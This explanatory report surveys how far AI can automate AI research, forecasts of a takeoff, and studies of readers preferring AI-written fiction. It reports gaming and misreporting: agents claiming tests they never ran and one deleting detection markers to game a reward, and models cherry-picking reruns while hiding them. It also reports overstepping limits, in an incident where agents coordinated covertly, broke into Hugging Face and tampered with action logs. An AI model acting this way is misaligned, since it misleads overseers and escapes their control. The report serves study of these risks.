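The rough size of AI's contribution also suggests that the loop was below the threshold on average. If AI has raised research effort about 1.7-fold since early 2025, while capability rose by at least 16 points on the public index, effort rose by about 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires about 15%. This comparison is crude, since a 1.7-fold rise in the pace of progress may require a larger rise in effort, and most of AI's help probably came from the latest models.

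METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details that would let others check this. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make very important contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life", though, and some thought such contributions could come soon.

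## Which parts of AI research can AI do without people?

An AI research project has roughly five parts: choosing a question, designing experiments, writing code, running the experiments and judging the results. AI now writes most of the code and can run experiments for days with almost no help. When given a question, the best model also designs experiments more efficiently than human experts. But AI has so far done badly at inventing new methods and at recognising when its own research isn't good enough.

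OpenAI found a similar split when it sorted its agents' work using a list of research tasks drawn up by Epoch AI. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), agents did more of every kind of research work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what they wrote. People set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided which systems to scale up.

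### How an automatic improvement loop works

AI comes closest to working alone when a program can score the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, improves computer programs in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives every version a score, such as its speed.
2. A controller, which is an ordinary program that manages the loop, picks some earlier versions that scored well and puts them in a prompt.
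3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change to the code.
4. The controller runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The best versions go into an archive, which supplies the next prompt.

The person still chooses the problem and defines success. The loop does the rest, and can repeat it thousands of times.

AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which freed an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so faster training of Gemini creates a feedback loop, but a weak one. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress.

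The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, has coding agents rewrite their own code and tests each new version on programming problems. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the software around it, such as better tools for editing files and a step that writes several solutions and picks one.

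Does this count as recursive self-improvement? Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a strict criterion: each successor must be able to make comparable further improvements with less work. A higher score on programming problems doesn't establish that by itself. But Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change, and it improved less. The revised agents therefore seem to have been somewhat better at making improvements, at least for 80 rounds. They could not revise everything, because some parts of the search process stayed fixed, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

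In 2026, researchers applied similar loops to training language models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model and keeps the edits that help. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the successful edits included adjusted constants and even a different random seed. Karpathy called the adjustments "real" but not novel, and found the agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

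Kirgis and colleagues list other loops that went further. In one, agents beat a human baseline at training NanoGPT quickly. In another, parallel agents found better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. In a third, called AIDE2, an outer loop revises the tools and instructions of another automated research loop and keeps the changes that score better on separate benchmarks. The method also works well outside AI research. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, as measured by hidden tests.

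All these loops need an automatic score because most proposals fail. If a loop tries 1,000 changes and an expert spends an hour judging each, the judging takes about half a working year.

The score must also be hard to raise without a real improvement, because the loop keeps any change that raises it. Suppose a change does nothing, but chance typically moves the score by about a point from one run to the next. The best of 20 runs will look almost two points better than the average, and a loop that doesn't account for chance will keep the useless change. It could keep a different random seed for the same reason.

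Zhang and colleagues found that their agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had never run. The researchers set up a loop that rewarded agents for no longer making these false claims, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them.

### Writing code and running experiments

AI has nearly reached the maximum score on standard coding tests. *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, which is about the highest score possible on a benchmark with some faulty questions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

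Real work is harder than these tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates that OpenAI published in November 2026 of how often its agents finished the tasks its researchers gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

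That is fast progress for seven months, but agents are still a long way from running projects alone. If an agent had a 46% chance of finishing each task, it would complete a project of five consecutive tasks without help about 2% of the time. A real agent should do better, because it can notice some of its failures and try again. Still, OpenAI found in September that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

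OpenAI cautioned that the rise may also partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand to agents. The improvement would look larger than it is if researchers had learned which tasks suit an agent, and smaller if they had started handing over harder work.

Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The second figure may be low because this code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. AlphaEvolve did well on similar problems, but people had first isolated a small piece of code and written a test for it.

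Agents have become good enough at troubleshooting to change how OpenAI's staff work. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

### Designing experiments

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could still make faster progress if its researchers learned more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models do this. In each of its eight unpublished tasks, a model works on a research problem by choosing an experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on an H100 (a widely used AI chip) or 120 hours have passed. The same coding agent writes and runs the experiments for every model, so a model can't score higher by being a better programmer.

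Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. A model that needed half as much chip time as the expert to reach the same score would be twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be slight or very large. Some tasks had as few as two experts, so the best attempt may also fall short of what the best specialists could do.

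The trend may matter more than the lead. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then. Doubling efficiency helps experiments as much as doubling the number of chips, so the trend is the most direct evidence yet that better judgement could ease a shortage of compute.

Models need fewer and fewer experiments to match the experts, but the final scores they reach by the end of the budget are improving no faster than before. By that measure, performance has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. A lead in efficiency on tasks that experts can already do need not carry over to problems that nobody has solved.

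### Choosing what to study

Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing the next step in projects that people had already begun. The evidence is less favourable for AI's ability to judge whether a project is worth starting.

Anthropic tested that kind of judgement with a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. In each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 picked it 48% of the time when it reasoned least, which is no better than chance, and 60% when it reasoned at the greatest length. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would pick it 77% of the time.

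Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, since a model might disagree with them and be right. The experts' initial preferences predicted those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals and Anthropic had kept only the confident ratings. If experienced researchers need a discussion to agree on which proposal is better, developers will find it hard to build an automatic score that could train a model to choose.

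A test in political science found the same weakness. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Inventing a new method

Large advances in AI often come from a new idea, such as the transformer, so Epoch AI tested whether models could produce one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published a training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the paper on this technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It gave each 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

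GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human technique, apparently by combining methods it already knew. The figure is 35% on a generous reading, but Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score best, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented old methods as new. A lab that relied on such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would use up some of the time they saved.

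This test was scored automatically, so an automatic score is clearly not enough for invention. Systems like AlphaEvolve try many small changes, each of which takes little compute to test. But a new training method may bring no benefit until several changes work together, and every test of it requires an expensive training run.

The comparison was also harsh, because published techniques are the successes among many ideas that people try. Most attempts by human researchers would fail this test too. TasteVal compared the models with what experts achieved on a limited budget, which partly explains why AI looks so much better there.

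Besides lacking ideas, AI models can struggle to make a technique work even when they already know it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was preparing its results, and both had probably seen the paper in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human technique, without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several experiments failed.

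Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, expects AI to keep making huge improvements in engineering but sees little evidence that it can produce insights that change a whole field. Such insights are rare among people too, and AI could greatly speed up ordinary research without them.

### Judging the results

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could carry a whole project through to a publishable paper. They took the research questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet made public. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and a separate allowance for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the result as they would a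 submission to a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran the agents. This surprised the people involved, because 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

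But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, but abandoned them after disappointing results on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budgets for AI use unspent. The authors also found the papers hard to read, and one called the prose "dense and heavily hedged".

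Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question, but the scores were too low for a slight bias to explain. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol also showed nearly all the same faults. Newer models may do better, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

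Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not cheat. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and provided code to reproduce every result. But they misjudged how much evidence a conclusion needs. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents repeatedly sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But it listed the fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to start again.

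This suggests AI may be better at criticising research than at doing it. If so, developers could use an AI critic's judgments as a reward in reinforcement learning, and open-ended research would become more like the tasks that can already be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't say whether the critic is good enough, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

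## How soon and how far do forecasters expect a takeoff to go?

A takeoff forecast usually combines three forecasts: when AI will be able to do AI research without people, how much progress will then speed up, and how far it will go before it hits limits. Forecasters who agree on the first can disagree widely about the others. By late 2026, several people in or close to the leading companies expected AI to be able to do AI research without people in 2027 or 2028. In models of the speed-up, several years of progress could fit into one, but modest changes to the inputs change the result a lot. Estimates of the limits are mostly educated guesses.

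### When will AI be able to do AI research alone?

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put a chance of "60%+" on "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 in *Import AI 455*. He defines this as an AI system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The forecast is therefore about what AI could do, and it could come true even at a company that still employs hundreds of researchers.

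Clark's figure for the end of 2027 is only 30%, because Clark has doubts about AI's creativity. But Clark thinks most progress comes from making systems bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so even an uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly. If nothing has happened by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that current methods have "some fundamental deficiency" that people must fix with a new invention.

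Clark's evidence is strongest on engineering. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small language model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Agents did less well at fine-tuning small models. The best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers made.

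OpenAI has an earlier date but a less demanding goal. In September 2026 it reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". This researcher would work under human supervision. OpenAI also said it had reached its previous goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition doesn't specify how reliably the intern must complete these tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

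Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate METR's time horizon and find that, by mid-2028, AI could complete AI research projects that take people several months. The result depends heavily on how fast the horizon doubles. In early 2026 the horizon was about 12 hours, meaning that the best model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it did at first, it would reach about five working weeks by mid-2028. If it doubled every three months, Chan and colleagues' figure for the period since 2024, it would reach almost four working years.

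Sceptics are less likely to name a date. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that experiments in having AI train better AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. He also thinks a mild form of the loop has run for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. This is an objection to treating the loop as new, and is compatible with Clark's dates.

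### How much would progress speed up?

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the first detailed model of the question, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. The report assumed that training a system able to do all of the work would take far more effective compute than training one able to do 20%. Davidson's central guess was about 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, closing that gap would take four years. But AI would do more and more of the research on chips and software along the way, which would shorten the wait. Davidson's median was about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance of less than one year.

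The size of the gap matters most in this model, followed by the growth of effective compute and the help that partly automated research provides. The gap is also the hardest of the three to check. Three years later, there is still no agreed way to tell whether AI can do 20% of cognitive work, so nobody can say what date Davidson's takeoff should be measured from.

In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought, started where the earlier model ended, with AI doing all AI research. Assuming the number of chips stays fixed, they estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would.

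These figures depend on three inputs. The first is how much research speeds up when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a working day. The new workforce could therefore be equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A shortage of compute for experiments would make research speed up much less than the workforce grows. The second input is the return to research, the ratio of λ to β, which determines whether progress then accelerates or fades.

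The third input is how much software can improve on a fixed stock of chips. If software were only six years' worth of progress from its limits, no explosion could deliver ten years' worth, however fast it ran. Davidson estimated this distance partly by asking people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain and having others review their guesses. He has since accepted that the range of his estimate should be much wider, which would make the most dramatic explosions more likely.

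Chan and colleagues make a simpler calculation. They average estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then ten times as fast as today.

That calculation leaves out any sudden jump when AI takes over, which would shorten the timeline, and shortages of compute and data, which would lengthen it. The return to research is also uncertain, because its plausible range extends below 1 in two of the three areas. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, which is odd because λ is supposed to allow for duplicated effort. If both λ and β were half as large, the return to research would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about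 32 months. With the original λ and β, it would take about 30 months if the first doubling took eight months instead of 4.5.

### How far could it go?

Chan and colleagues accept that the return to research must eventually fall below 1, because physics limits how much software can get out of a chip. They do not estimate when. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design and chip production. Software can improve fastest, but only until it reaches the limit of what existing chips can do. The other two loops raise that limit, but more slowly.

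A software explosion could therefore stop early and still leave AI far more capable than it was. The slower loops might then continue for years. Forecasters who say a takeoff will "fizzle out" may be describing the software loop, while those who say it will transform the world may be describing the last of the slower loops.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combined all three forecasts in one story. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of the year. Its authors thought events would probably move somewhat more slowly than in the story. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had gained attention for an earlier forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that forecast could be read years later as "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Kokotajlo then worked at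 OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* relied heavily on METR's time horizon and added the condition that AI must finish tasks as quickly and cheaply as people do. The forecast date therefore depended on how long a task AI would have to master before it could replace programmers, and on whether the growth in time horizons would keep speeding up. The group later concluded that both were serious weaknesses. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that perhaps no finite horizon means coding is fully automated, and that disagreements about the shape of the trend lead to vastly different dates.

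The forecasts have moved a long way in both directions:

- In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the median date for full coding automation three to five years later than in April. Most of the change came from a better model of how AI speeds up research, and less of it from new evidence.
- In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. This date is for an "automated coder", which a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers.
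- In August, the group added two new ways to forecast coding automation, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. Dates moved slightly earlier. But the group also began to allow for the training that most software improvements need, which made a very fast takeoff less likely.
- In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, all the authors came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027.

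A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

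They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and that trend points to late 2027. Another method, based on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, gives mid-2028.

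The group also ran its full model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which is how it interpreted METR's estimate. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. The dates became later when the group also required progress to be 1.2 times as fast in May, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the simulations that met both conditions than in most of the original set.

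The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it appears, because several use figures from one company over a few months, and the METR report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. Even the most aggressive version of the filtered model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7-fold or more by November, so the histories that survived the filter were unusual and may match the number for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for the flaw in their model but could not reach a firm conclusion. If AI's real contribution is closer to 1.3-fold, which the figures for all developers would suggest, much of the case for moving the date into 2027 disappears.

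### What did forecasters expect in 2025?

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked directly about acceleration. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

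The two groups' forecasts moved closer when they imagined that AI could already beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Imagining the same success on day-long, automatically scored tasks made little difference to either group's forecast, since many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. This fits more recent evidence that AI does far better on short, scored tasks than on whole projects.

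The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. The experts gave each of four extreme events a median chance of more than 18%. These included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters put each below 0.5%. The gap remained even in forecasts that assumed progress would become three or ten times as fast, because many superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

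The medians are not very reliable, because the survey had only 18 participants and some of them seem to have understood the question differently. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is less than threefold. It is based on one company's benchmark scores, compared with a later baseline than the survey's.

Time is also short, because the last two-year period that could count runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. If progress ran at twice the old pace in 2027, it would have to run at four times the old pace in 2028 to qualify. Still, a rough doubling only 14 months after the survey makes the superforecasters' 8% look too low.

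### How good is the record, and who is forecasting?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. That is a respectable result for such a bold forecast, but progress varied widely between measures. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's help to researchers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for most of the 65%. Revenue was at 80% in the original grading and has since overtaken the forecast.

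By November, the same group calculated that AI's help with research was five months ahead of the scenario. This is probably partly because that help grew extraordinarily fast in 2026, and partly because the ways of measuring it are too poor to show whether progress is ahead of or behind the scenario.

More cautious forecasters have instead expected too little progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt saw no particular reason to expect "qualitatively faster AI progress over the next 2 years". According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the software engineering predictions she had made on January 14, 2026, already felt "much too conservative" about a month later.

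Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's expectation that "powerful AI", Amodei's term for a Nobel-level system, will arrive by early 2027. That date is only weeks or months away, and models are much closer to Nobel level in programming than in writing novels.

Many of these forecasters have something to gain from their predictions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Clark's prediction in the same week as a research agenda from Anthropic's new institute, and described the company's identity as "wrapped around warning the world about AI risk". Investors may pay more for a company that seems close to automating research. Clark notes that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up with that aim, had just raised $500 million. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell a model, but it campaigns for a pause, and short timelines make a pause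 seem more urgent.

These interests are a reason to check the arguments, and they do not all favour the same policy. A company that warns of an intelligence explosion also invites regulation. The people with the strongest commercial interest also see the best evidence, including the data that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Superforecasters have less at stake but know less about what happens inside the companies. Clark's forecast relies mainly on public evidence, so outsiders can examine it.

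### Why would speed matter?

On September 28, 2026, Chan and colleagues, a group of prominent researchers, published a paper warning that society was not ready for an intelligence explosion. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) highlights one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work laid much of the foundation for today's AI. The group also includes Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Clark. Several of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

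They judge that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They also acknowledge that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow AI's effects on other technology. They argue that governments must prepare in advance because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, independent inspectors to examine the most capable systems, and governments to develop ways to pause automated research.

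Speed is most clearly dangerous where a threat can grow faster than the defence against it. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. In computer security, where attack and defence both happen mostly in software, defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

A fast takeoff would also leave less time to find mistakes in the AI systems themselves. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI tested roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. People found out and could investigate before those agents had trained any successors.

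In a fully automated loop, a fault in one system could pass to the next. Clark gives a simple illustration in which each generation preserves 99.9% of the behaviour its developers intended, so about 95% remains after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. Real faults would not add up so neatly, and people could correct some of them. How many they could correct depends on how long each generation takes. They would have more than 12 years to notice the drift over the first 50 generations if each took three months, but less than a year if each took a week.

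## Do readers prefer stories and essays written by AI?

Forecasts of a takeoff rest mainly on AI's progress at programming and other verifiable tasks. Fiction is different because only readers can judge whether a story is good, and they often disagree. In blind comparisons, general readers tend to prefer short pieces of fiction by AI to human ones. Trained writers have preferred the human text, except when researchers fine-tuned a model on the books of the author it was imitating. In all of these tests, people gave the AI some of its material, ranging from a theme to a whole passage to rework.

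### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon ran the most detailed comparison so far in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025, updated November 2026). They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage, then wrote their own version of it. Writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

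Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

Readers then saw an AI passage beside a human one with the same content, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written of the two. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The 28 writers were the expert judges, but none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain.

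The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens for each time it doesn't, so a passage that readers choose 80% of the time has odds of 4. The odds ratio here is the AI passages' odds of being chosen divided by the human passages' odds. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, a higher ratio means they preferred the AI passages, and a lower one means they preferred the human passages.

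| Judges | Prompted AI, quality | Prompted AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.87 | 8.16 |
| General readers | 1.82 | 1.06 | 5.42 | 16.65 |

A ratio of 0.5 is as strong a preference as a ratio of 2 in the opposite direction, so the experts' 0.13 is as strong as 7.7 in the AI's favour would be. On quality, they preferred human writing to prompted AI much more strongly than they preferred fine-tuned AI to human writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reported an 82.7% expert preference for human writing, which became a 62% preference for AI after fine-tuning. These figures are not a second confirmation, because their paper appears to describe the same experiment. It has the same 28 writers and 50 authors, but 131 lay judges instead of 516.

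Fine-tuning seems to have worked largely by removing bad habits. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, readers were less likely to prefer those that looked most like AI, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, they accounted for about 1%. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, and training on more of an author's text did not bring larger gains. GPT-4o could evidently write much better prose than it usually did, and fine-tuning brought this out without a more capable model or a feedback loop.

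The test also suited the fine-tuned models unusually well. The researchers cut each author's books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. This is almost the same task as the test. The models were not reproducing memorised text, since the test passages were left out of the training and the results shared little wording with the originals. But a single book yields roughly a hundred or more training examples, so each model had been trained on this task far more than any of the human writers had practised it.

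Neither side had to invent the scene, because the famous author had already decided who was in it and what happened. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can turn someone else's outline into prose that readers like, but it isn't evidence that AI can think of the scene itself.

### Stories on a set theme

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.

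The study has been publicized several times, so it can look like several studies. An earlier version, *Bot or not*, had 1,498 readers in its main experiment and found the same pattern. The "new study" that Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) covered in December was the same study.

If ChatGPT worked from the themes alone and not from the human stories, it had to invent its own plots, which would make the result better evidence about storytelling than a comparison of two versions of the same scene. About 280 people read each story, which is enough to show how much readers like that story. But three stories are a tiny sample of human fiction, and one dull choice would lower a third of the human ratings.

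The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence set up a contest with stronger human writers. Lawrence and three other established authors each wrote a short story on the same subject, and ChatGPT 5 wrote four more, according to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. The human writers included Robin Hobb, who is known for a series of novels that spans decades. The stories were rated by 964 people, many of them fans of Lawrence, who didn't know who had written which. An AI story came first, and the AI stories also had the higher average rating, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

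This result is more impressive than beating graduate students, because Lawrence's *Prince of Thorns* alone has sold more than a million copies. But PC Gamer fairly calls the exercise "armchair statistics", and it has the same weakness as the Villanova study, with only four stories on each side. Novelists who are used to working over hundreds of pages may also not be at their best in a short story.

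The largest comparison gives the weakest evidence about unaided writing. In March 2026 the journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published a quiz in the *New York Times* that showed readers pairs of short passages and asked which they preferred. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz in support of their own result, report that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI's writing.

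But the newspaper had asked the AI, Claude, "to choose an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version, according to the quiz's instructions as quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026). The 54% therefore shows that readers slightly preferred Claude's reworkings to the originals. The post describes some of the human passages Claude chose as not especially good, and says that anyone who reads modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them.

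AI's lead of 54% to 46% among 86,000 readers is too large to be due to chance, but it could easily be due to the choice of passages. The quiz had only five pairs, and replacing one weak human passage with a better one might have reversed the result.

### Why experts and general readers disagree

General readers leaned towards the AI's writing in all four tests, but the experts' preference depended on how the researchers had set up the model. The judges' reasons help explain the difference. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's analysis, lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a passage for being "easier to follow". Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and whether the imagery and sentence structure served the meaning.

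AI models are very good at writing prose that is easy to follow. Developers train them on the preferences of many different people, and the psychologist Cameron Jones, who was not involved in the Villanova study, told reporters that this gives them a somewhat average, inoffensive character that appeals to nearly everyone. This is more of an advantage with a reader who has five minutes and no particular expectations than with one who has seen the same effects many times.

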